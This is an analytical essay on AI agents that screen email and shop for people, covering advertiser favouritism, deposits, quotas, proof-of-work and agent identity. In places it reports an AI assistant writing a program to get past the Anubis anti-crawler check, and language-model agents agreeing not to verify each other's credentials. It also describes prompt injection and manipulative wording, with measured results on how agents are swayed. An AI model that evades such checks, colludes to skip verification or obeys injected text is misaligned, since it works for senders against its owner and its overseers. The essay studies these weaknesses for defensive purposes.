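Robo-advisors show that outside rules can help, but only to a point. Some earn money by putting customers in the company's own funds or by paying low interest on uninvested cash. American law already required investment advisers to act in clients' interests and gave the public a formal way to comment on the rules. But in 2025 regulators withdrew a proposal to extend conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, which the industry had opposed.

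Gamba and colleagues want a similar duty for AI agents, and records of the agents' actions that outsiders can inspect. They worry that companies are already settling the main questions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other services. Anyone can propose changes to the protocol, but user groups have no formal standing. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, hold the seats on the governing board of the foundation responsible for it.

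For now, recipients have some choice of AI agent. Siegler uses Gmail but prefers agents from three of Google's competitors to Google's own. That choice depends on Google continuing to let outside agents read Gmail, much as ad blockers depended on what Chrome allowed.

### If advertisers pay the gatekeeper

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and a place in an AI briefing is worth paying for. In the congestion model, competing senders spend $10 a day trying to get their messages among the twenty that a recipient reads. A provider could collect that money instead by selling the twenty places.

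The company behind Adblock Plus did something like this in 2011, when it began to let "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default and charged larger advertisers to take part. German courts upheld the practice. An email provider could likewise include a paid category of relevant offers in its briefings. If the provider labelled them, users would at least know they were advertisements.

Favouritism could also arise without senders paying for it. Around 2011, YouTube changed the main goal of its recommendations from clicks to viewing time, which was arguably a better sign that people liked a video and also created more room for advertisements. Similarly, a provider might train its agent to prefer emails that lead to purchases, because purchases suggest that the user found the emails useful. This would tend to benefit well-known companies with large advertising budgets, even if nobody at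 the provider intended it. An audit cited by Gamba and colleagues found that Amazon's recommendations favoured its own brands over comparable products. None of their cases shows an email provider favouring senders who buy its advertisements.

Meta says that Muse does not share conversations or the data on its virtual machine with Meta's advertising systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this promise. The promise limits the use of Alice's mail to target advertisements at her, but it does not rule out Muse favoring senders because they are Meta customers. A subscription weakens the motive for such favoritism but does not remove it, since a company can charge both users and senders.

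If advertisers' emails appear in briefings more often, the provider may be favoring them, or people may want to hear from companies they know. To separate these explanations, researchers could set up many similar small businesses, choose at random which of them buy advertising from the provider, and send the same messages from all of them to volunteers with ordinary email histories. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of messages that reach the briefing, they would need about 1,100 messages from each group. They would also have to keep the volunteers from seeing the advertisements, in case familiarity changed how they treated the emails.

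Recipients could also help test the agent by rating the messages that barely made it into their briefings. If they consistently rated those from advertisers lower than those from everyone else, the agent would be holding advertisers to a lower standard. The provider has the data to run this test on millions of users, but an outsider would need the provider's cooperation, a court order or many volunteers.

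## Persuading a filter that understands language

A sender who can't buy a place in Alice's briefing can still try to persuade the gatekeeping agent to include the message. Spammers beat early filters by adding words that the filters treated as signs of legitimate mail. A gatekeeping agent responds to what a message means, which gives senders three ways to influence it.

The theatregoer who noticed the double charge could give Alice's agent true and relevant information, such as the date, the order number and the two amounts. A web design agency could exploit the agent's biases by sounding confident, mentioning famous clients or writing before its rivals do. A fraudster could try prompt injection by including text that the agent takes as an instruction rather than as content to judge. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering, like the phishing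 emails that trick people.

Information helps Alice because people with a real reason to write can supply it more easily than others can. Many genuine complaints will include an order number that matches her records, and almost no fake ones will, so her agent should treat a message with a matching number as more likely to be worth reading. Anyone can write in a confident tone, so tone should not change the agent's estimate. If it does, the sender gains and Alice loses some time. A successful prompt injection is worse, because the agent then serves the sender instead of judging the message for Alice.

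Persuasion, manipulation and injection are hard to separate in practice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate from manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses scrutiny. But an award is both a reason to trust a restaurant and a way to impress a careless reader. Injection can also be hard to tell apart from a legitimate request. A letter may ask whoever opens it to pass it to the manager, and a good secretary would do so. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple attempts to override the agent's instructions. An agent therefore can't protect itself just by looking for text that reads like a command.

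### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence can sway a model that shops for somebody. They showed models two products with equivalent ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to the description of one. They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures the sentence's influence. The table gives some results for headphones, as percentages of the price.

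| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's card says one in ten returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 |

The last row is the clearest case of bias, because GPT-4o accepted a 22% higher price for the cheerful description even though both descriptions state the same return rate. The expert recommendation is harder to classify. When the researchers added the sentence about audio experts to the description of a coffee machine, it raised the price GPT-4o would accept by only about 2%, compared with about 22% for a recommendation from suitable experts. GPT-4o responded to relevance, as a sensible shopper would, but it could not check whether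 any expert had recommended the product.

Some of these models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and the percentages changed by several points when the researchers reworded the task. A model can also have a low percentage because it reacts strongly to price, not because it ignores the sentence. Still, the differences between models are large enough to matter.

The experiment in *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) more closely resembles an inbox. Five models played a professor who receives emails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. The models always agreed to a single request, so the researchers made them choose between requesters. Most models then favoured PhD candidates. Three large models favoured requesters from poorer countries, while two small ones favoured those from the Global North. The order of the options also affected the small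 models' choices between academic ranks.

A professor might approve of giving priority to people in need. But a gatekeeping agent with room for twenty messages has to choose between senders all day, and its owner may not know which senders it favors. A sender can also falsely claim to be a PhD candidate from a poor country.

Gatekeepers may favour the style of mach-written messages over that of messages written by people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) lists three known biases in language models that act as judges, which respond to a text's position, its length, and whether they wrote it. If the last bias carries over to email, an outreach agent that runs on the same model as the recipient's gatekeeper has an advantage over a person who writes their own letter.

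### The first offer wins

A market lets researchers observe agents that question each other before choosing. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated one at Microsoft, in which assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers and service agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received priced offers and paid for one. The customer's gain was

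(value of the order if it met every requirement, otherwise zero) − price

The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so a customer who bought the right items at an average price gained as much as the business took in.

When given the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did much worse at comparing offers. Across models, assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in the building market its assistants still accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

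Accepting the first offer harms a customer only if a better one arrives later, and another of the experiments suggests that this happens. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led assistants to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. In such a market, a business would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food.

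Businesses could also put manipulative text in their descriptions, including false credentials, false claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors, and weaker and stronger prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. False credentials and false claims of popularity also influenced the small models. Resisting manipulation and comparing offers seem to be separate skills, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

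Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with the models of late 2026, but two related studies also find that early offers have too much influence. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first price posted in a trading game anchored traders on the other side as well, although the rules gave them no reason to follow it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained selling agent that pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never spoke to another who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent sounded out all three buyers before settling on one, so training can probably correct the habit.

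Alice can avoid much of the problem, without retraining anything, by having her agent collect messages and compare them twice a day in random order. Senders then gain nothing from speed, whereas if the agent filled the day's twenty places as messages arrived, they would have a reason to write at one minute past midnight. The random order matters because models can also favour items by their place in a list. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which position strongly affected which of eight products a model bought, and telling the model to ignore position did not significantly help.

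### When sellers adapt

Senders will change their behaviour once many recipients have agents. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated the same process in a car rental market where language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each seller advertised a daily rate of around $70 and made up its margin with two charges in the small print, one for returning the car without enough fuel and one for a pre-ticked extra that an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters then received assistants.

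When sellers could not respond, renters with assistants spent $13.70 less a day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from avoiding the taxis that renters without assistants had to take when they failed to complete a booking, as sometimes happened. Sellers cut the hidden charges and raised the daily rate by $4.40, recovering about half of the fee income they had lost.

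Renters who never got assistants lost an average of $0.38 a day in the thirty markets with language models, with a margin of error of $0.94, so they may have lost nothing. A simpler simulation with fixed rules had predicted a loss of $3.60 a day. These renters paid the higher rate, but they also benefited when sellers dropped a charge for everyone. The evidence is unsettled, because the first ten markets showed a loss of $1.71 and the next twenty showed none. In a version with a different family of models, whose sellers charged few hidden fees to begin with, renters without assistants saved $4.70. The simulated renters also read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field studies put the figure for real shoppers at 1% or less.

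Email users without agents have less reason for optimism. When a seller drops a fee, customers without agents benefit too, but a sender will keep writing to everybody as long as enough people read the messages. Suppose agents block every unwanted message for their owners, people without agents read everything, and senders can't tell the two groups apart. If each reading earns the sender $0.50, a message that costs half a cent remains profitable until fewer than 1% of recipients lack an agent. The Storm botnet made its money from that kind of small remaining audience.

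Sellers in the simulation could also obstruct the assistants. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the share of assisted renters who cancelled in time fell from 97% to 13%. An email sender could similarly put the important part of a message where an agent can't read it, such as behind a login, though a cautious agent could discard the message for that reason.

### Conspicuous to a person or to a machine

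People notice whatever stands out, and sellers profit from that. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked whether AI would end this advantage. In their model, a shopper who values quality at θ per unit gains θq − p from a product of quality q and price p. When shoppers compare two products themselves, they give full weight to whichever attribute differs proportionally more and multiply the other by δ, a number between one half and one.

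This example uses invented numbers, with θ at $10 and δ at 0.7. In every pair of these products, prices differ proportionally more than qualities, so the shopper undervalues quality.

| Product | Quality | Price | True gain | Gain as the shopper sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $30 | $20 | $5 |
| B | 4 | $22 | $18 | $6 |
| C | 2 | $10 | $10 | $4 |

A shopper who sees only A and C buys A. Suppose an AI assistant correctly ranks all three products by true gain and shows the shopper the best two, A and B. The shopper notices the $8 difference in price, buys B and ends up $2 worse off than with A. An agent that chooses for the shopper would pick A. Because no person sees the products side by side, standing out gives a product no advantage.

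Most current email tools are closer to the assistant. Cora's briefings and Google's AI Inbox reduce hundreds of messages to a short list, and a person picks from it. A sender who makes the list still benefits from an alarming subject or a large round number. To remove that advantage, Alice would have to let her agent decide which messages to answer and accept the risks.

Removing the distortion doesn't always help shoppers either. Before AI arrives, both sellers' prices in the model are proportional to δ, so when δ is 0.7, they are 30% lower than if shoppers saw quality clearly, as an agent does. If a platform sells A and B, and the agent adds only a weak outside alternative such as C, both prices can rise, leaving shoppers as a group worse off.

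Manipulation is ruled out by the assumption that the AI knows exactly what each shopper wants and ranks products by their true gain. Sellers choose only a price, and nothing they write can affect the ranking. A real agent has to estimate quality partly from what sellers write. If the best-seller sentence swayed the agent as much as it swayed GPT-4o, it would help B as much as a price cut of about $2.80, enough to overcome A's $2 advantage. Delegation would then reward sellers for getting a machine's attention instead of a person's.

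### What defences can do

Programmers solved a similar problem with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs anything from the form. Under the same principle, the agent would treat every email as data to judge and take instructions only from Alice.

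Language models can only approximate a separation between instructions and data. They predict the next piece of text from everything before it, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that the technology doesn't inherently distinguish the two. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark which text came from outside, and the resistance of some models in Magentic Marketplace suggests that training helps. But the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025 and compared the problem to scams. Even a perfect separation wouldn't remove bias, since GPT-4o treated the sentence about audio experts as data and still overpaid.

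It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. IT Brief UK summarises the NCSC's advice as controlling which systems an AI component can reach and what actions it can trigger. Suppose the part of Alice's agent that reads strangers' mail can only return "show", "hold" or "archive" for one message at a time. An attacker who completely fools it can only get a message into her briefing. If the same part can also search her calendar and send replies, the attacker may learn when she is abroad. The restriction is less convenient for Alice, because that part can't use her calendar to judge whether a message is urgent.

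Reading messages one at a time also stops one sender from influencing how the agent judges another, but it makes rationing harder. The models that played professors agreed to every request when they saw only one, so the agent would probably need to score each message and compare the scores afterwards.

Outside checks are the best protection against false claims. Alice's agent can look for the double charge in her payment records, or look up an award on the organiser's website. At a cent per web search, checking each of 2,000 messages once would cost $20 a day, but checking only the hundred most doubtful would cost $1. Some simulated markets, including one in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), let buyers challenge a seller's guaranteed claims after a sale, so they don't have to check everything in advance.

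Checks have two weaknesses. Senders can plant support for their claims on the web. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every seller's products less often, so sellers as a group lost. Checks also don't catch descriptions that are true but slanted. In a small test on one pair of products, twelve truthful versions of the same description ranged in value from 2.3% to 8% of the price.

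### One model in many inboxes

When people trained spam filters on their own mail, each person's filter was different. If millions of recipients use the same model to screen messages, a tactic that gets past one recipient's filter may get past many others.

Suppose a tactic raises the share of unwanted messages that get through from 1% to 3%. If the sender gains $0.50 each time a message is read, the tactic adds one cent to the value of each message. That comes to $10,000 across a million recipients and $100 across 10,000. A tactic that costs $5,000 to develop is therefore worth developing only against a widely used model. Prompt injection is probably such a tactic, because getting it past a well-defended agent takes skill.

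Finding a persuasive phrase costs much less. Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials for each sentence. At about 300 tokens per trial, that would cost around 70 cents on Anthropic's mid-sized model, which a sender could afford even for a small audience. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller rewrite product descriptions using sales data. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Tactics this cheap are worth trying even without a shared model, though sharing one increases the profit.

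A shared model also has an advantage, because its provider can correct it for everyone, as webmail providers did when they used pooled spam reports to improve their filters. That works best against fraud, because people report it. Few people will report a mildly dull pitch that reached their briefing through good phrasing. Routine upgrades can also stop a tactic from working. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of products to the top row.

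Using different models would give recipients some protection, since the best-seller sentence that was worth 13% to GPT-4o was worth less than 2% to Claude Sonnet. It would also protect honest strangers. Someone with a true story might write to ten editors, each with an agent that misses three in ten wanted messages. If the agents err independently, the chance that all ten miss the story is about six in a million. If they all run on one model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 30%. Editors' instructions and past mail differ, so the real figure would be somewhere in between.

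## Deposits, quotas and identity for AI senders, 2025 to 2026

A clever sender may be able to persuade a gatekeeping agent that judges messages by their content. Deposits, quotas and identity checks don't depend on content, so good writing doesn't help a sender get past them. The most detailed recent test of deposits is the October 2026 simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, in which up to 16,000 agents could contact each other only through their inboxes.

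### Deposits in a simulated society

Messages in the simulation stay outside the language model until the recipient decides what to read. Ordinary code first discards invalid messages and applies fixed rules about senders, without using any tokens. A reading rule then picks a limited number of messages for the model to judge. The simplest rule takes them in order of arrival. Others take the newest first, select messages close to the agent's published interests, or let the model choose after it reads one line of each.

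Under another rule, the recipient sets a deposit and reads messages that include it before any others. The sender gets the deposit back only if the recipient reads and answers the message. This is harsher than an attention bond, which the sender gets back unless the recipient claims it. With a deposit, an honest sender can lose money just because the recipient never read the message.

The agents had two kinds of task. The first, arranging meetings, mainly tested memory. When an agent organised 20 meetings at once and lost the oldest replies as its memory filled up, 97% of its proposals repeated times somebody had already rejected. In the second, 24 agents shared a private interest, and a requester had to find ten of them before its request expired.

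Under heavy spam, the search found none of the 24 when agents read messages in order of arrival. It found about 60% when agents read messages with deposits first and the requester had a directory or a perfect matching service for finding recipients. This held for societies of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents.

The zero is by design, because the researchers chose enough spam to overwhelm arrival-order reading. Only genuine requests carried deposits in these runs, so a deposit was a perfect sign of a wanted message. The missing 40% is probably mostly due to the models failing to recognise matches, since they found only 51% to 53% of the group in a separate check. The steady result across sizes is also less impressive than it looks, because each agent received similar traffic however large the society was, and agents with identical information shared one answer. A run with 16,000 agents therefore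 needed only 6 to 23 calls to the model.

Sreedhar and colleagues then varied how many agents used the deposit rule on a real email network with 1,005 members. In a direct search, the requester wrote straight to the best matches. In a forwarded search, the requester wrote to four contacts, each of whom could pass the request to two more, and so on for a few steps. The table compares the share of matches each search found with the share it found when every agent used deposits.

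| Agents that use deposits | Direct search | Forwarded search | f^3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% | 34% |

Forwarded requests took 3.7 steps on average. If a share f of inboxes read the request, its chance of getting through 3.7 steps is f^3.7, which roughly matches the simulation's results. Most unsolicited email goes directly to its target, so the direct column is the better guide to it. In that column, the benefit grows roughly in proportion to adoption. Someone who relies on introductions through friends of friends would do much worse. The simulation also assumes that every genuine sender posts a deposit from the start, which real senders would have little reason to do while few recipients asked for one.

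### When spammers pay too

In a further test, spammers also posted deposits. When they posted half the required sum, they got no priority. When they posted the full sum, recipients went back to reading messages in order of arrival, and when they posted double, recipients read no genuine requests.

These simulated spammers don't stop when they lose money, so the test can't show whether a deposit would deter them, which is half of its purpose. The congestion model gives an idea of that effect. With twenty readings a day worth $0.50 each and a sending cost of half a cent, 2,000 messages arrive. If spammers must also put up a 10-cent deposit and always lose it, only about 95 messages are worth sending. If they double the deposit to get ahead, about 49 are worth sending, which is still enough to fill all twenty places ahead of an honest sender who posted 10 cents. A required deposit of 50 cents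 would stop them because it would take everything they earn from being read. A software firm that earns $5 from each reading would still pay, so the recipient has to base the deposit on the unwelcome sender who earns the most per reading.

A separate experiment compared the cost of the reading rules. Each agent received 32 short messages and could read four or sixteen of them. It needed to answer one of the messages, and eight of the others also carried deposits.

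| Reading rule | Target found, 4 reads | Tokens | Target found, 16 reads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 500 | 53% | 753 |
| Deposits first | 39% | 434 | 100% | 371 |
| Closest to published interests | 49% | 410 | 81% | 598 |
| Model chooses | 77% | 1,177 | 96% | 1,341 |
| Perfect retrieval | 100% | 249 | 100% | 249 |

With four reads, letting the model choose worked far better than any other practical rule, but it used nearly five times as many tokens as perfect retrieval. The deposit rule did about as well as picking four of the nine messages with deposits at random, which finds the right one 44% of the time. When the agent could read all nine, the deposit rule always found the right one.

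Reading all 32 messages took 740 tokens, fewer than having the model choose which to read, and produced the right answer just as often. Having a model choose is therefore worthwhile only when messages are longer or memory is limited. The model also read offers its owner could not afford as often as affordable ones, and took the budget into account only when it replied.

For a person's inbox, the savings from deposits are small. Someone who receives 2,000 messages this short each day and reads half would save 12 to 61 cents a day on Anthropic's mid-sized model by using deposits instead of the model's choice. A better argument for deposits is that manipulative wording cannot affect them, but Sreedhar and colleagues did not include manipulative messages, so they could not measure that advantage.

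### Two papers a month

A quota limits each sender without taking any money. The clearest recent case is arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteers check each submission for basic standards, and submissions compete for their limited time. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation.

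The archive had tried other measures first, including three listed by Gault (2026). In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless, according to Avasthi (2026), they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced year-long bans for people who submit AI slop.

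Submissions reached a record 42,152 in the month after the cap began, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth at the average pace of the previous two years would have produced about 41,500, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. But one month is a short trial, and the total was unlikely to fall anyway. At two papers each, 42,152 submissions require at least 21,076 submitters, and most scientists probably never write two papers in a month, so the cap affects only the few who do.

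Those few may be the submitters who burden moderators most. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which delays everybody else's papers by days or weeks. If the heaviest submitters now send two papers instead of ten, moderators could be better off even as total submissions rise. The share of moderators' time spent on these authors would therefore measure the cap's success better than the number of submissions.

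Avasthi points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. Each submission therefore puts half of a month's allowance at risk, which works like a deposit for people with many papers to send but doesn't affect someone with only one. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers have, when AI lets some people do good research much faster. The objection is fair, and it applies to any quota. Under this one, a careful scientist with five good papers has to hold back three, just like someone with five bad ones.

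Co-authors can also share the cap easily, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to take turns. Ten co-authors can submit twenty papers a month between them. A stranger who wanted to use their allowances would need to persuade them to put their names on the work, and most scientists care about their reputations. That makes arXiv's quota much stronger than a quota on email addresses. A limit of one email per address would not have stopped the agents that filled the philosopher Jeff Sebo's inbox, because each could have sent just one.

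### Anubis

Proof of work has returned as a way to protect websites from AI crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. The best-known example, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash before the page loads. At the usual setting, the answer must produce a hash that begins with 16 binary zeros, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. This is a sixteenth of the work needed for a 20-zero Hashcash stamp. The visitor can then use the site for a week.

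Ormandy, in *Anubis*, estimated what this costs a crawler. He assumed that 11,508 sites used the program, one for each person who had marked it as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub. A machine that Google lends out for free could try about two million hashes per second. Solving one puzzle for every site would take it

11,508 × 65,536 / 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds

or six minutes of free computing for a week's access to all of them.

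That assumes the crawler needs one pass per site. Symbiote, a commenter on Hacker News, had found over a million requests to one site from more than 500,000 network addresses, and another commenter replied that a crawler with that many addresses would need a pass for each. On Ormandy's machine, 500,000 passes take about four hours and twenty minutes. At the dollar a day that Laurie and Clayton allowed for a computer, this costs 18 cents for one site and around $2,000 a week for all 11,508. That is far more than the cost of one pass per site, but a company that trains AI models can afford it. Symbiote also thought the addresses belonged to hacked computers, in which case their owners would pay for the computing.

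Anubis's puzzle takes people longer than it takes crawlers. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) estimates that an efficient program solves it in about 1.3 milliseconds and a browser in about 130, before accounting for differences in hardware. Including page loading, a person waits between one and five seconds. Zakaria doesn't know how many puzzles people solve, but every million solved per day, at two seconds each, would take about 23 years of human time annually. Some text browsers and screen readers can't solve the puzzle at all. Zakaria's own AI assistant encountered Anubis while reading a Linux mailing list and wrote a program to get through.

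Anubis still stops crawlers whose operators haven't adapted, and some of its defenders say it has ended scraping heavy enough to overwhelm a site. Its protection weakens as crawlers adapt, and by August 2025 there were reports, relayed in *Anubis for Debian Server?* (Andy, 2025), that crawlers had learned to solve its puzzles. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the Anubis documentation says proof of work should only supplement stronger checks, such as identifying a visitor's software by its technical traits.

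An email stamp would cover only one recipient rather than a week of browsing, but at 1.3 milliseconds per stamp, an outreach agent could still stamp a million messages in 22 minutes.

### Paid contact and agent payments

The messaging service Telegram runs the closest thing to Scott Fahlman's "interrupt rights". Telegram's *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More* announced that users who receive many messages can charge anyone outside their contacts a fee to message them, which they receive in Stars, Telegram's internal currency. www1.ru (2025) dates the feature to March 2025 and adds that users can exempt people or whole groups. Telegram's developer documentation also includes refunds, so the fee could in principle work as a deposit instead of postage. Figures on how many users charge and how many strangers pay don't seem to be public.

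x402 is a payment method for AI agents, named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which went almost unused for decades. For each purchase, such as a piece of data, the agent makes a small payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the value of an ordinary one. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) counted 91.5 million transactions on one payment network and 28.2 million on another over a period beginning in May 2025.

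Few of these transactions show that agents are buying things. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intermediary covers the network fees and the records don't show who controls a payment, so anyone who wants a high count can produce one almost for free. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* gives a total of over 200 million transactions by June 2026, but cites an analysis by the data firm Artemis that classed more than 95% of the activity as technical signalling, not trade. In another Forkast report, Artemis calls about half of the transactions artificial, for instance because one wallet was both buyer and seller. The two figures probably measure different things. The second report puts real spending at only $28,000 to $40,000 a day, with an average payment of 32 cents, which implies roughly 90,000 to 125,000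 payments a day. About 4,000 wallets account for 90% of spending, according to a joint analysis by Visa and Artemis reported in The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

Software can thus handle payments of a few cents between programs that have no prior account with each other, which John Levine doubted in 2005. But 200 million transactions in a little over a year is about half a million a day, far fewer than the 90 billion that the bank in Levine's example might have had to check.

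Some of the money goes towards finding people to contact. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* describes StableEnrich, a service that combines several databases of businesses and people and charges sales teams' agents pennies per request for leads. Such payments add to the cost of a message, as postage would, but senders make them only because finding the contacts another way would cost more, and the recipients get none of the money.

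### Three kinds of identity

A signed request shows which key an agent used, much as a DKIM signature shows which domain signed an email. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a merchant check a shopping agent's identity, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which has users sign a mandate tied to the contents of a purchase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that systems replace agent identities within minutes, so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

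A spammer may not need to steal anything, because anyone can get a valid signature by opening an account with a company that signs for its customers. Spammers did this with webmail accounts, and robocallers did it with phone companies. A prompt injection can also take over an honest agent that holds a valid key. The recipient then sees a genuine signature on a message the agent's owner never wanted to send. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an attacker can abuse an agent's access without changing the underlying model.

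Proof of personhood shows that a human is behind the agent and limits how many identities that human can have. It is the free identifier that Friedman and Resnick suggested as an alternative to making newcomers earn trust. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes it for web browsing. A person's browser would use up one proof at each site that asked, and the site's publisher would provide the same kind of proof. The proofs would start from an official digital identity. Sites could use that identity to link a person's visits if browsers handed it over directly, so the proposal adds a step between the identity and the site.

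Quotas need to count people rather than agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that an agent has no biological identity, so a system that counted agents would have to define a unique agent by its model, operator and abilities. One person could then create thousands of unique agents. With proof of personhood, all of a person's agents could share one quota, whatever domains they wrote from.

People could rent out their quotas, however. The most a sender would pay is

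messages allowed × profit per message

If everyone may write to 20 strangers a day and an outreach firm makes 5 cents on each message, a person's quota is worth up to a dollar a day. Somebody who never writes to strangers loses nothing by renting it out, and a dollar a day is a lot of money in many countries. A quota of one stranger a day would fetch at most about $18 a year, which might not be worth the trouble, but a journalist or a recruiter could hardly work under that limit. A thief who took over a person's phone might also be able to use their quota, and the victim might not notice until they found it used up.

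Kgomo argues that an agent making first contact should provide a verifiable account of its delegation, not just proof that some human exists. The account should show that the sender is an agent, who authorized it, what it is authorized to do, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. His example is an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from an agent that called itself a journalist. The agent said that a human reviewed its decisions about what to publish, but this didn't mean a human had approved the email.

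Published designs cover most of the parts for such a stamp. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) has a human owner issue the agent a signed credential that lists its permissions and expires on a set date, though the owner can cancel it early. Suppose the owner of Valdris, the agent that sold a Dungeons & Dragons adventure, had signed one for twenty emails to games sites before the end of September. A gatekeeping agent could check the signature and the date, but not how many emails Valdris had already sent. Enforcing the limit requires someone to keep count. *Provable Authority* does this by deducting each action from a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential, much like the ticket server in Microsoft's Penny Black project.

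| | What the recipient learns | How to rent it | How to steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Which key or company signed | Open an account with a company that signs | Copy the key, or hijack an agent that has one |
| Proof of personhood | That a person with some quota left stands behind it | Pay people for their quotas | Take over somebody's device |
| Delegation stamp | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | Pay somebody to lend their name | Copy the owner's key or the agent's credential |

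A delegation stamp helps the recipient most but takes the most privacy from the sender. An employee who wants an agent to pass a journalist evidence of fraud would have good reason to refuse one. A marketing firm could truthfully sign every unwelcome pitch, so the stamp would mainly help recipients block senders. The newsletter that blocked ColonistOne's domain could instead block ColonistOne's owner, who could not get around the block by changing domains.

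Stamps also get harder to check when agents hire other agents. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, but *AI Identity* says there is no working standard for checking these chains of delegation, and calls this the central gap in accountability. Gatekeeping agents may also skip the check. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment in which language-model agents could verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed not to. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking credentials before the model sees the message, as in the inboxes described by Sreedhar and colleagues.

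## Possible equilibria and what each requires

An attention contest is in equilibrium when neither side gains by changing only its own agent's strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the congestion model, 2,000 messages a day competing for twenty readings is an equilibrium, because a sender who drops out saves half a cent but gives up a 1% chance of earning 50 cents, which is worth the same on average.

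### The model with deposits

Let f be the chance that the recipient reads a message, g what the sender gains if that happens, and c the cost of sending. The sender also puts up a deposit d and has a chance φ of losing it. An unwanted sender keeps writing as long as

f·g > c + φ·d

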